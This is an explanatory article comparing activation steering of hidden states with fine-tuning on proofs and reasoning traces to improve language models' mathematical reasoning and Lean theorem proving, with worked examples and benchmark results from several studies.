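# Steering hidden states or fine-tuning on proofs: two ways to improve a language model's reasoning

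## The two methods and what is being compared

Activation steering and fine-tuning are two ways to change how a large language model reasons. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state while it writes, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set by earlier training. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights so that the model imitates example proofs and worked solutions, or so that a checker accepts more of its answers. Researchers have tried both methods on mathematics, where a program can often check whether a result is right.

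### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "The square root of 49 is", the last token is "is". The model looks this token up in a table to get a list of numbers, which each layer then updates in turn. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies, the list has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

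Each layer adds to the hidden state twice, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. An attention block gathers information from the tokens so far (here, one would hope, from "square root" and "49") and adds the result to the state of "is". A feed-forward block then computes something from the updated state alone and adds that as well. If x is the state that enters the layer:

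- after attention, x′ = x + Attn(x and the states of earlier tokens)
- after the feed-forward block, x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

Both blocks add to the list rather than overwrite it, so a layer's output is the original list plus everything that every block has added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds to the stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

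After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token (ideally "7"), appends it to the text and runs the layers again. A long proof takes thousands of these rounds.

During generation, the program that runs the model replaces the hidden state h between two layers with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, scales it. Every later layer then computes from the edited state. Through attention, the edited states also affect later tokens. The edit is one line of code, and removing it restores the original model.

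Fine-tuning changes the functions Attn and FFN themselves, so the amount a block adds can change differently from token to token. A plain steering vector adds the same amount to every token it is applied to. The two methods also act on different quantities. In the algebra of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning a block F changes F(x) but not the x that bypasses the block, while steering after the block acts on the sum x + F(x). The two methods can therefore express different functions.

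### Three cases that are easy to confuse

The word "steering" covers two quite different procedures, and a reader can easily credit one with the results of the other.

In training-free steering, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, records the hidden states and subtracts one set's average from the other's to get the steering vector. Kirtania and Iyer (2025) did this in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* with models that write formal proofs. One set of prompts held bare proof steps and the other held the same steps with reasoning in ordinary language, so the vector pointed roughly towards reasoning informally first. The procedure needs only forward passes, which run the model without changing its weights, but the researcher still has to choose which layer to steer and how strongly.

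A trained steering vector is also added to the hidden states, but it comes from gradient descent. Training starts with an initial vector, measures the steered model's error on training examples, adjusts the vector to reduce that error, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), an early example, searched for the vector that made a frozen language model most likely to produce a given sentence exactly, and repeated the search for each sentence. In the smallest version of GPT-2, such a vector has at most 768 numbers.

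Fine-tuning proper changes the model's weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 65,536 trainable numbers, though LoRA usually corrects many matrices at once. A steering vector at one layer of the same model has 4,096. Fine-tuning can be supervised (SFT), where the model imitates given solutions, or use reinforcement learning (RL), where a checker rewards the model's own successful attempts.

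These methods can be combined. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes using a steering vector during SFT, whereas earlier work had applied vectors only to finished, frozen models.

Whether a vector is trained matters because a training-free vector differs from a fine-tuned model in two ways: it isn't optimised on examples, and it can't change the same parts of the computation. If the fine-tuned model does better, we can't tell from that result alone which difference was responsible. A trained vector helps separate the two because it is optimised on the same data as the fine-tuned model but can change only what a training-free vector can. If it performs nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, most of the gain did not require new weights.

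### Where steering came from

Training-free steering of language models took its present form in 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only one pair of prompts. They recorded a model's hidden states for "Love" and for "Hate", subtracted the second from the first, and added the scaled difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model continued with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that brought up weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

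A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made such edits part of a wider programme that also detects concepts like honesty in a model's hidden states. Their methods for making a model more honest raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model.

A vector from one pair of prompts is noisy, and activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with opposite answers, so nearly everything except the behaviour cancelled out. They steered Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear),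 and found that large multipliers degraded the text. They also did an early comparison with fine-tuning on the same questions. For three of the seven behaviours, adding or subtracting the vector moved the fine-tuned model further in both directions.

This early work steered models toward topics, tones and traits. It is easy to see whether a model has mentioned weddings, but a proof is correct only if every step holds. Steering might still help with proofs because of what Turner and colleagues call an elicitation overhang. They hypothesize that models have abilities that ordinary prompting fails to bring out. If a model could find a proof but tends to start with the wrong approach, adding a fixed vector to its hidden states might be enough. It is harder to see how that vector could supply a lemma the model never learned.

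### Proof data and what counts as correct

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* has a proof two lines long, about a natural number k and a function f from natural numbers to natural numbers:

```
example (h₁ : f 0 = 0) (h₂ : k = 0) : f k = 0 := by
  rw [h₂]
  rw [h₁]
```

The top line states the theorem that f k = 0, given the assumptions f 0 = 0 (named h₁) and k = 0 (named h₂). The proof state starts with one open goal, f k = 0, with the two assumptions listed beside it. The next line is a tactic, a command that transforms the proof state. Here `rw`, short for "rewrite", uses h₂ to replace k with 0, and the goal becomes f 0 = 0. The last line uses h₁ to replace f 0 with 0. That leaves 0 = 0, which Lean proves automatically, and the proof is complete because no goals remain. A tactic that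 cannot make progress fails with an error.

The tactics build a proof term, which is a full record of the argument, and Lean's core checker, the kernel, verifies it. A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but not an incorrect proof, according to the Lean language reference.

A language model can use Lean as a person does, one tactic at a time. It receives the proof state as text and proposes a tactic, and Lean returns either a new state or an error. Other models write the whole proof at once. Either way, the model usually gets many tries, and the number allowed per theorem is its search budget. The proof data used for fine-tuning can be pairs of a proof state and the next tactic, complete Lean proofs, or proofs in ordinary language.

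The kernel's check is the strictest test in this field, but it covers only the formal statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that an accepted proof does not show that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements for more than half of the problems in a standard benchmark. After they corrected the discrepancies, the best accuracy of a full pipeline, which translates a problem into Lean and then proves it, rose from 40% to 70%. This weakness matters less for comparing steering with fine-tuning when both versions of a model get the same formal statements.

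No kernel can check a proof written in ordinary language, so a person or another model has to judge it, and either may miss a gap. A final numerical answer is easy to check against a key, but a match doesn't show that the steps are valid, because a model can reach the right number through a wrong argument. A method that raises answer accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily improve the model's proofs.

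### The benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks that recur in this literature ask for formal proofs.

- **miniF2F** has 488 formal statements of competition and course problems, 244 for validation and 244 for testing.
- **PutnamBench** takes its theorems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. It had 640 of them when Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, released it, and the Lean part that Kirtania and Iyer used a year later had 657.

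The other four ask for a final answer.

- **GSM8K** consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- **MATH500** is a selection of 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a larger collection of competition problems.
- **AMC**, the American Mathematics Competitions, sets papers of 25 multiple-choice questions, and a common test set has 40 problems from 2023.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 questions with whole-number answers, and its two papers a year make a set of 30.

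Benchmark size matters when two scores are close. One more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points on a year of AIME, where a gain of that size can be luck, but by only 0.4 points on miniF2F and less than 0.1 on GSM8K.

The formal and informal tests also share some sources. miniF2F draws on AMC, AIME and MATH as well as the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025). *MiniF2F* (2021), the benchmark's original paper, acknowledges that its coverage is uneven because geometry and combinatorics are hard to express in some of the proof systems it was built for.

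miniF2F is also no longer a hard test for the best systems. Jiang and colleagues list a 2025 system, Seed-Prover, that solved 243 of the 244 test problems. miniF2F is still useful here because many steering experiments use much smaller models with plenty of room to improve, and the comparison is about how much a method changes the same model's performance.

### Four points of comparison

The obvious measure is accuracy, meaning how many more problems a given model solves after the change. The comparison means little unless the amount of search stays the same, because a prover with more tries can score higher with no change to the model. In the miniF2F results that Jiang and colleagues collect, one prover had a single attempt per theorem and another had 32 search runs of 6,400 generations each.

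Transfer is the effect of either method on problems unlike those used to compute the vector or train the model. Fine-tuning on Lean proofs might help a model with word problems, make no difference, or damage skills it already had. A steering vector could also damage existing skills, but only while it is applied.

The tuning burden is the work of finding settings that help. For steering, these are mainly the layer and the strength, which researchers should choose using a development set of held-out problems that don't count toward the final score. Fine-tuning also has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

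The resources compared include the computation needed to make the vector or train the weights, any computation the method adds to each later run, and the examples each method needs. Even a vector made without training needs contrasting prompts, and fine-tuning needs either proofs to imitate or a checker that can reward the model's own attempts.

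## How a steering vector for reasoning is built and applied

Training-free steering subtracts one average hidden state from another and adds α times the result while the model writes. For reasoning, the two averages come from texts that differ in how much, or how well, they reason. If D₊ is the set with the wanted property, D₋ is the set without it, and h(p) is the hidden state recorded on text p, the steering vector is

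v = (average of h(p) over D₊) − (average of h(p) over D₋)

Researchers call v a difference-of-means vector. The variants below use different texts, get a direction from them in a different way, or add it at different tokens. Some also train a small extra network, but none changes the language model's own weights.

### Choosing the contrast

Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including those the researcher didn't intend. If the reasoning texts are also longer and contain more equations, the vector will point partly towards length and equations.

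The easiest contrast to set up is between two prompts for each question, one telling the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) and one telling it to answer directly. Because both prompts contain the same question, its content mostly cancels out. The vector Kirtania and Iyer used for Lean proofs comes from a similar pairing.

A contrast between correct and incorrect reasoning is closer to what a researcher wants, but good negative examples are hard to find. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) considered three kinds. Asking the model for a wrong answer worked poorly, perhaps because a model that gives one on request is reasoning well. Questions the model had got wrong worked better, although some of its "wrong" answers were just unexpected. The third kind was strings of 75 random characters,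 which give a stable reference point, but a vector built from them must also encode the difference between language and gibberish.

A third option is to contrast parts of the model's own reasoning traces. This suits reasoning models, which developers have fine-tuned to write long traces before they answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 traces by behaviour, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty. For each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states where it occurred and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The researchers measured how often each behaviour appeared, so their results don't show whether the answers improved. Researchers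 can also get a vector for brevity by contrasting long and short solutions to the same problem.

Researchers must choose which token's hidden state to record, whatever contrast they use. Many studies use the last token of the text, because attention lets its hidden state include information from all the tokens before it.

### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers. On two texts with reasoning, the model produces (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and on two plain texts, (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), so the steering vector is their difference, u = (1, 0, 1).

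Now suppose the model is writing and its hidden state is h = (2, 1, 1). In this simplified example, the model scores each possible next token directly from this state. Each token has a list of numbers, and the model multiplies each entry of the state by the matching number in the list, then adds the products to get the token's score. Token A, which might begin a line of reasoning, has the list (0, 1, 2). Token B, which might be an immediate answer, has (1, 2, 0).

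| α | Steered state | Score of A | Score of B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.8 | (2.8, 1, 1.8) | 4.6 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.2 | (3.2, 1, 2.2) | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Each unit of α adds 2 to A's score and 1 to B's, so A overtakes B at α = 1. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the top-scoring token, the output doesn't change before that point. Under random sampling, the effect is gradual. If A and B were the only tokens, A's probability would rise from 27% to 45% to 55% over the three rows.

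The example also shows how steering can go too far. If a third token, C, has the list (3, −5, 0), it scores only 1 without steering, but each unit of α adds 3, so C overtakes A once α passes 2. A large enough α gives the highest score to whichever token is most aligned with the vector, however badly that token fits the text. In a real model, further layers process the edited state before the final scores are computed, so researchers have to find the right α by experiment.

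### Early results on reasoning tasks

Højer and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the simplest, the model had to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" with the right name. The second used short deductions from bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles, such as working out what Gertrude is afraid of, given that she is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves. The third was GSM8K. They computed vectors from training examples, added them at the middle layer and measured accuracy on separate test examples.

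The small Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, improved slightly on the name task but could not do the other two adequately. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on both bAbI and GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model has to find the total. Without steering, it added 2 and 1/2 to get 2.5. At α = −2.6, it wrote the same opening steps, but then calculated the white fibre as half of 2, or 1 bolt, and got 3. On another problem, the model answered correctly without steering but made an arithmetic error at α = 3 and got the wrong answer.

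It's hard to say how much the method helped. Højer and colleagues plot accuracy against α but do not tabulate the gains. The GSM8K curve is jagged, and they chose the best α using the test problems, so part of the peak could be luck. A vector computed from bAbI raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as one computed from GSM8K, so both vectors may contain something general about solving problems. But Højer and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so some of the effect could also come from disturbing the model in almost any direction.

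A 2025 bootcamp project, *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, reimplemented a related method whose vector separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need recall. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the steered base version of Llama-3.2-1B beat the instruction-tuned version and came close to the 23% scored by a small reasoning model. This result is too narrow to support the title. Instruction tuning had added only about 3% on this test, so it was easy to beat, and the project did not compare steering with fine-tuning on worked solutions. The write-up lists random vectors and other benchmarks as checks that were not done.

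### Principal components, probes and per-input optimisation

A difference of means weights every pair equally, so peculiarities of individual texts end up in the vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) can be used to try to filter them out. It takes the difference within each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is meant to capture the contrast without the peculiarities.

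The first component from PCA can miss what the pairs have in common. In the worked example, the two pair differences are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Standard PCA first subtracts their average, which leaves (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1), so the first component is (0, 0, 1). This loses the 1 in the first position, the only nonzero value the differences share. PCA also doesn't fix a sign, because a direction and its opposite explain the same variance. This may be why the PCA vectors in Højer and colleagues' GSM8K experiment helped only at negative α.

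A probe is a small classifier trained to tell the two sets of hidden states apart. If it is a logistic regression, it has one weight for each entry in the hidden state, and a researcher can use these weights as the steering vector. A probe can give less weight to entries that separate the sets poorly because they vary a lot within each set. This method trains only the classifier, not the language model.

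All these methods push every hidden state in the same direction, even one that already looks like reasoning. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, instead compute a separate edit for each state. They first train a two-layer classifier f on 2,000 pairs of responses with and without step-by-step reasoning. During generation, whenever f gives the current state h₀ less than a 50% chance of belonging to reasoning, the program searches for a new state h that maximises

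log f(h) − λ · d(h, h₀)

where d measures the distance from the original state. The first term pulls h towards states that look like reasoning, and the second keeps it near where it started so that the text stays fluent. The search takes up to 200 small gradient steps and stops once f reaches 90%. The program repeats it for each new token, in about half of the layers.

They compared the methods on four base models, which have had no fine-tuning after their initial training on text. These are the GSM8K accuracies in per cent:

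| Model | Unsteered | Difference of means | PCA | Probe | Per-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6 | 23.6 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

The methods rank in a fairly consistent order, but the gaps between them are small. On Qwen1.5-4B, per-input optimisation solved about five more of the 1,319 test problems than the probe direction did. Wang and colleagues also set the strength of every rival vector to 1. Vectors from different methods can have very different lengths, so the same strength can change the hidden states by very different amounts. In a separate test, they varied the strength of the probe vector, and even at its best setting it did worse than their method. They acknowledge a more basic limit, that editing hidden states can only bring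 out abilities the model already has.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another way to deal with unintended differences. It is a small network trained to represent a hidden state using a few active features out of many, then reconstruct the state from them. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as commas or numerical expressions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state. Researchers can use these directions as candidate steering vectors and leave out the ones for commas.

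Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires gradient descent on many hidden states, but no reasoning examples. Other researchers can reuse a trained SAE for the same model, but many models have no published SAE.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 write two versions of the solution to each of 100 problems, one describing the steps in words and the other giving only the symbols. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare which features were active in each version. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's removed features for punctuation, which were about equally active in both. They then steered with one of the features that differed most. On a version of Llama-8B fine-tuned on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 85.7% on GSM8K and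 from 78.6% to 83.4% on a set of competition problems. The steered models also wrote longer answers to the questions they had answered most briefly without steering.

For models without an SAE, the researchers look for the direction on which the differences between the two accounts have the largest total projection, ignoring sign. This vector did about as well as the SAE-based one. On the same model it reached 85.7% on GSM8K and 83.0% on the competition problems, and it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70% to 74% on GSM8K. The GSM8K results come from the same 300 problems the researchers used to look for good features and strengths, and a 3-point difference on that set is nine problems. The 100 problems used for the contrast also came from the competition set.

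He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, directly compared SAE features with a difference-of-means vector, which they call dense because it isn't limited to a few features. Both contrasted chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones on GSM8K training questions, and both acted only at the first generated token. They then tested them on GSM8K and on a logical deduction task from Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of problems that language models used to find difficult. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

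| Model and test | Direct prompt | + dense vector | + SAE features | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 24.5 (17) | 68.4 (88) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 34.5 (32) | 34.6 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 8.4 (6) | 16.2 (46) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 50.8 (3) | 56.0 (3) | 61.6 (53) | 77.2 (146) |
| Qwen3-4B, BBH | 83.2 (13) | 83.6 (13) | 88.4 (74) | 98.8 (458) |
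| Gemma-3-4B, BBH | 59.6 (5) | 59.6 (5) | 65.6 (191) | 50.0 (161) |

The gains over the direct prompt look very large because that prompt tells the model to answer without explanation, and steering mostly undoes this instruction. In one Llama example, steering changed the most likely first token from the start of an answer, such as a number, to "Let", as in "Let's". An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt scored higher than steering in five of the six rows, although it usually needed more tokens.

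The SAE features beat the dense vector in every row, by the most on Gemma. Sparsity may not be the only reason. He and colleagues tried candidate features one at a time on training problems and kept those that helped, but they tuned only the strength of the dense vector. They also used five features for Qwen3-4B and ten for Gemma-3-4B. Still, the dense vector did almost nothing on Qwen3-4B, and it didn't change the length of the BBH answers on any of the three models, so it seems not to have started any reasoning on BBH.

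The main Llama feature was somewhat more active under chain-of-thought prompts than under direct ones, but its activity had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (r = −0.02 under chain-of-thought prompting). The feature seems to trigger step-by-step writing without improving the steps.

### Steering only at chosen points

Reasoning models already write long traces, and they often keep rechecking an answer or switching approach when continuing would work better. Steering at every token would also affect tokens in the middle of a calculation, so some methods steer only at the points where the model could continue, recheck or switch approach.

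Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, which works this way and needs no training. They had each model solve 1,000 problems from the MATH training set, split the traces at blank lines and sorted the pieces by keyword. A piece containing "Alternatively", for example, counted as a transition to a new approach. Other keywords marked reflection on earlier steps, and everything else counted as execution. The steering vector is the average hidden state at the blank lines of execution pieces minus the average for reflection and transition pieces. During generation, SEAL adds this vector to the hidden state only at blank lines.

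They tested SEAL on two small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces and on the larger QwQ-32B-Preview. The same vector, computed from MATH problems, served for all three benchmarks below, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Cells show accuracy before and after steering, with the change in average length in brackets:

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
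| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0 (−30%) | 74.1 → 82.0 (−50%) | 18.5 → 28.5 (−16%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 89.4 (−21%) | 88.0 → 88.4 (−29%) | 44.5 → 51.7 (−13%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4 → 91.0 (−19%) | 95.4 → 95.7 (−25%) | 62.5 → 63.5 (−12%) |

On the harder MATH500 problems, QwQ lost 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, lowering the scores of words like "wait" and "alternatively". This raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH500 to 76.6%, most of the way to SEAL's 78.0%, but it helped the 7B model less and slightly hurt QwQ.

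SEAL assumes that a keyword marks a real decision to reflect. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on 541 keyword-marked points in the 1.5B model's traces. They cut each trace just before the marked piece and let the model continue ten times. The behaviour never returned at 292 points, and it returned at least eight times out of ten at only 36. On average, it returned in 17% of continuations.

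They argue that the other points dilute the vector. If a hidden state contains the reflection direction only when the model is committed to reflecting, an average over all 541 points contains about 17% of that direction plus noise. An average over the 36 stable points contains about 90%, which is 5.4 times as much. But averaging fewer states cancels less noise. If the noise is independent from point to point, the average over 36 points is about 3.9 times as noisy as the one over 541, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only about 1.4-fold.

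That was still enough to matter. Zhuang and colleagues kept only the stable points and also removed four directions that mostly encoded the content of the question. They then applied the vector to the same model and, without recomputing it, to two related models with the same architecture. On MATH500, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
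| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 72.6 | 75.2 | 81.2 |

Most of the gain over SEAL came from the filtering. In shorter runs, filtering alone added 7 points, while removing question content added 1.6. Five vectors built from random sets of data points as small as the filtered set averaged the same as SEAL, so the smaller sample did not cause the gain. Zhuang and colleagues chose the eight-out-of-ten cutoff on MATH500 and then reported results on the same problems, which is a weakness. Reusing the vector on the other two models gives better evidence for the vector itself, although those models were tested on the same questions. No model received gradient updates, but the filtering required 5,410 extra short generations.

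The steering strengths (α) in these studies can't be compared. SEAL's default is 1, while Zhuang and colleagues use −100 because they scale their vector to length 1 and subtract in the opposite order.

### Replacing the vector with a learned map

Adding one vector moves the average of the verbose states to the average of the concise ones but leaves the spread around it unchanged. In *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) try to match the whole distribution with a method called FlowSteer. They train a small network to predict, for any hidden state, which way to move next on the path from verbose to concise. At each blank line, the program follows these predictions from the current state to an endpoint and replaces the state with that endpoint, so different states get different edits.

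FlowSteer keeps the language model's weights fixed but requires training a separate network. This training takes up to 24 hours on one GPU for a 32-billion-parameter model and uses hidden states from 1,000 to 3,600 problems. In the comparison with SEAL, both methods used the same data, layers and steering points.

Averaged over five benchmarks, FlowSteer scored 58.0% against SEAL's 56.5% on the 1.5B model, 74.5% against 73.1% on the 7B model, and 87.1% against 82.4% on QwQ-32B. It also used 3% to 9% fewer tokens. FlowSteer's whole advantage on QwQ-32B comes from 30 AIME and 40 AMC problems, of which it solved eight more than SEAL. These few problems have a large effect because the average gives each benchmark equal weight. SEAL did better on the 500 problems of MATH500, scoring 92.8% against 91.0%. Li and colleagues tried several strengths for both methods and reported the best.

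### Accuracy gained and tokens saved

In these experiments, accuracy often rose whether steering made answers longer or shorter. Writing more helps a model that was told to answer at once, while writing less can help a reasoning model that repeats itself. When answers get shorter, it is easy to mistake finishing within the length limit for better reasoning, because every experiment limits length and counts an unfinished answer as wrong.

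FlowSteer reports the average length of correct answers separately, so the length of the wrong ones can be estimated. On MATH500, the unsteered 1.5B model got 66.6% right. Its correct answers averaged 2,390 tokens and all its answers together averaged 4,785, which means that the wrong ones averaged about 9,560. The limit was 10,000 tokens, so the model probably never finished most of its wrong answers. SEAL cut the overall average by 33% but the length of correct answers by only 16%, so much of the saving came from having fewer very long traces. The same change probably explains much of the rise in accuracy to 78.2%.

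The token limit matters even more in the control-point experiments, where the unsteered model scored 18.2% with 1,024 tokens and 60.8% with 4,096. Steering also helped the model reach answers that extra length alone did not. Without steering, the same model scored well below 78.4% in the FlowSteer experiments even with 10,000 tokens, while with the filtered vector it reached 78.4% with 4,096.

For a model that seldom gets stuck, the main benefit of steering is shorter output. With SEAL, QwQ-32B-Preview gained at most 1 point on the three full benchmarks but generated 12% to 25% fewer tokens.

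## How fine-tuning on proofs and reasoning traces works

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures the model's error, calculates how each trainable weight affects that error (the gradient), and adjusts those weights to reduce it.

### Imitating finished proofs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs examples that pair an input with an output to imitate. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts such pairs from existing Lean code. It splits each proof into steps, with the proof state as the input and the next tactic in the proof as the output. The two-line proof shown earlier would give two examples: the goal f k = 0 with the tactic `rw [h₂]`, and the goal f 0 = 0 with `rw [h₁]`.

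If the input is x and the output consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training program minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.30 to the loss, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 100% adds nothing. The gradient pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p and pushes down every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. The largest changes therefore come from tokens the model considered unlikely.

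This loss measures agreement with the given text, which can differ from correctness. In the example, `rw [h₂, h₁]` would prove the whole theorem in one step. But the target after `rw [h₂` is a closing bracket, so training makes the comma less likely.

The same loss works for whole proofs, with the theorem as x and the complete proof as y, and for reasoning traces, with a question as x and a worked solution as y. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models from the previous section by training on such traces. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of writing formal proofs. When a model predicts one tactic at a time, Lean checks each step before the next, but this takes many calls to Lean, and long proofs remain hard. Writing the whole proof in one pass takes less computation, but an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof*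 that a whole-proof model must also infer the proof state after each tactic, while a step-by-step model can read it from Lean.

The supply of human proofs limits SFT. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has about 255,000, and few resemble competition problems. Developers therefore generate most of their data. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) translated informal problems into Lean statements and had an existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, try each one twice. They kept only the proofs that Lean accepted, which left about 800,000 examples, and trained their family of provers on the easy problems first. When the reasoning and proof together exceeded 8,192 tokens, they kept only the proof.

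They later trained on new variants of these problems without checking the proofs in Lean. In a random sample of 2,000 proofs, 87.8% compiled, so about one in eight was faulty. SFT can use such data because computing the loss requires only text to imitate.

### Expert iteration

A prover can also produce its own training data, in a loop called expert iteration:

1. The prover attempts a large set of theorems, usually many times each.
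2. Lean checks the attempts, and the program discards those that fail.
3. The developer fine-tunes the prover on the successful proofs, using the SFT loss.
4. The improved prover attempts the theorems again.

The loop needs theorem statements but no human proofs of them. The prover learns nothing from theorems it never proves and little from those it always proves, so Kripner and Straka sample both kinds less often. As a result, it works mostly on theorems it sometimes proves. Before training on a proof, their program tries deleting tactics one by one and keeps any deletion that leaves the proof valid. In one representative run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Their small prover, built from scratch, reached 50.8% on miniF2F with a budget of 16.

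In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a short thought in ordinary language before each tactic, the behaviour that Kirtania and Iyer later tried to bring out with a steering vector. Mathlib contains tactics but not the thoughts behind them, so the researchers gave GPT-4 a proof state and the tactic the proof's author had used, and asked for reasoning that would lead to that tactic. GPT-4 did poorly when it had to produce the reasoning without seeing the tactic.

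The researchers started from InternLM2-Math-7B, whose earlier training included Lean code. They first fine-tuned it on plain pairs of states and tactics, then on thoughts written by GPT-4, and then ran two rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model tried to prove every training theorem 32 times, and they kept up to three successful proofs per theorem. The table gives results with 32 attempts per test problem, and its last column covers 320 held-out theorems from Mathlib.

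| Stage | New training examples | miniF2F | Mathlib theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, prompted with examples | none | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| SFT on states and tactics | 231,240 | 29.5% | 30.6% |
| SFT with GPT-4's thoughts | 52,438 | 32.8% | 35.6% |
| Expert iteration, round 1 | 32,231 | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Expert iteration, round 2 | 19,324 | 34.8% | 39.4% |

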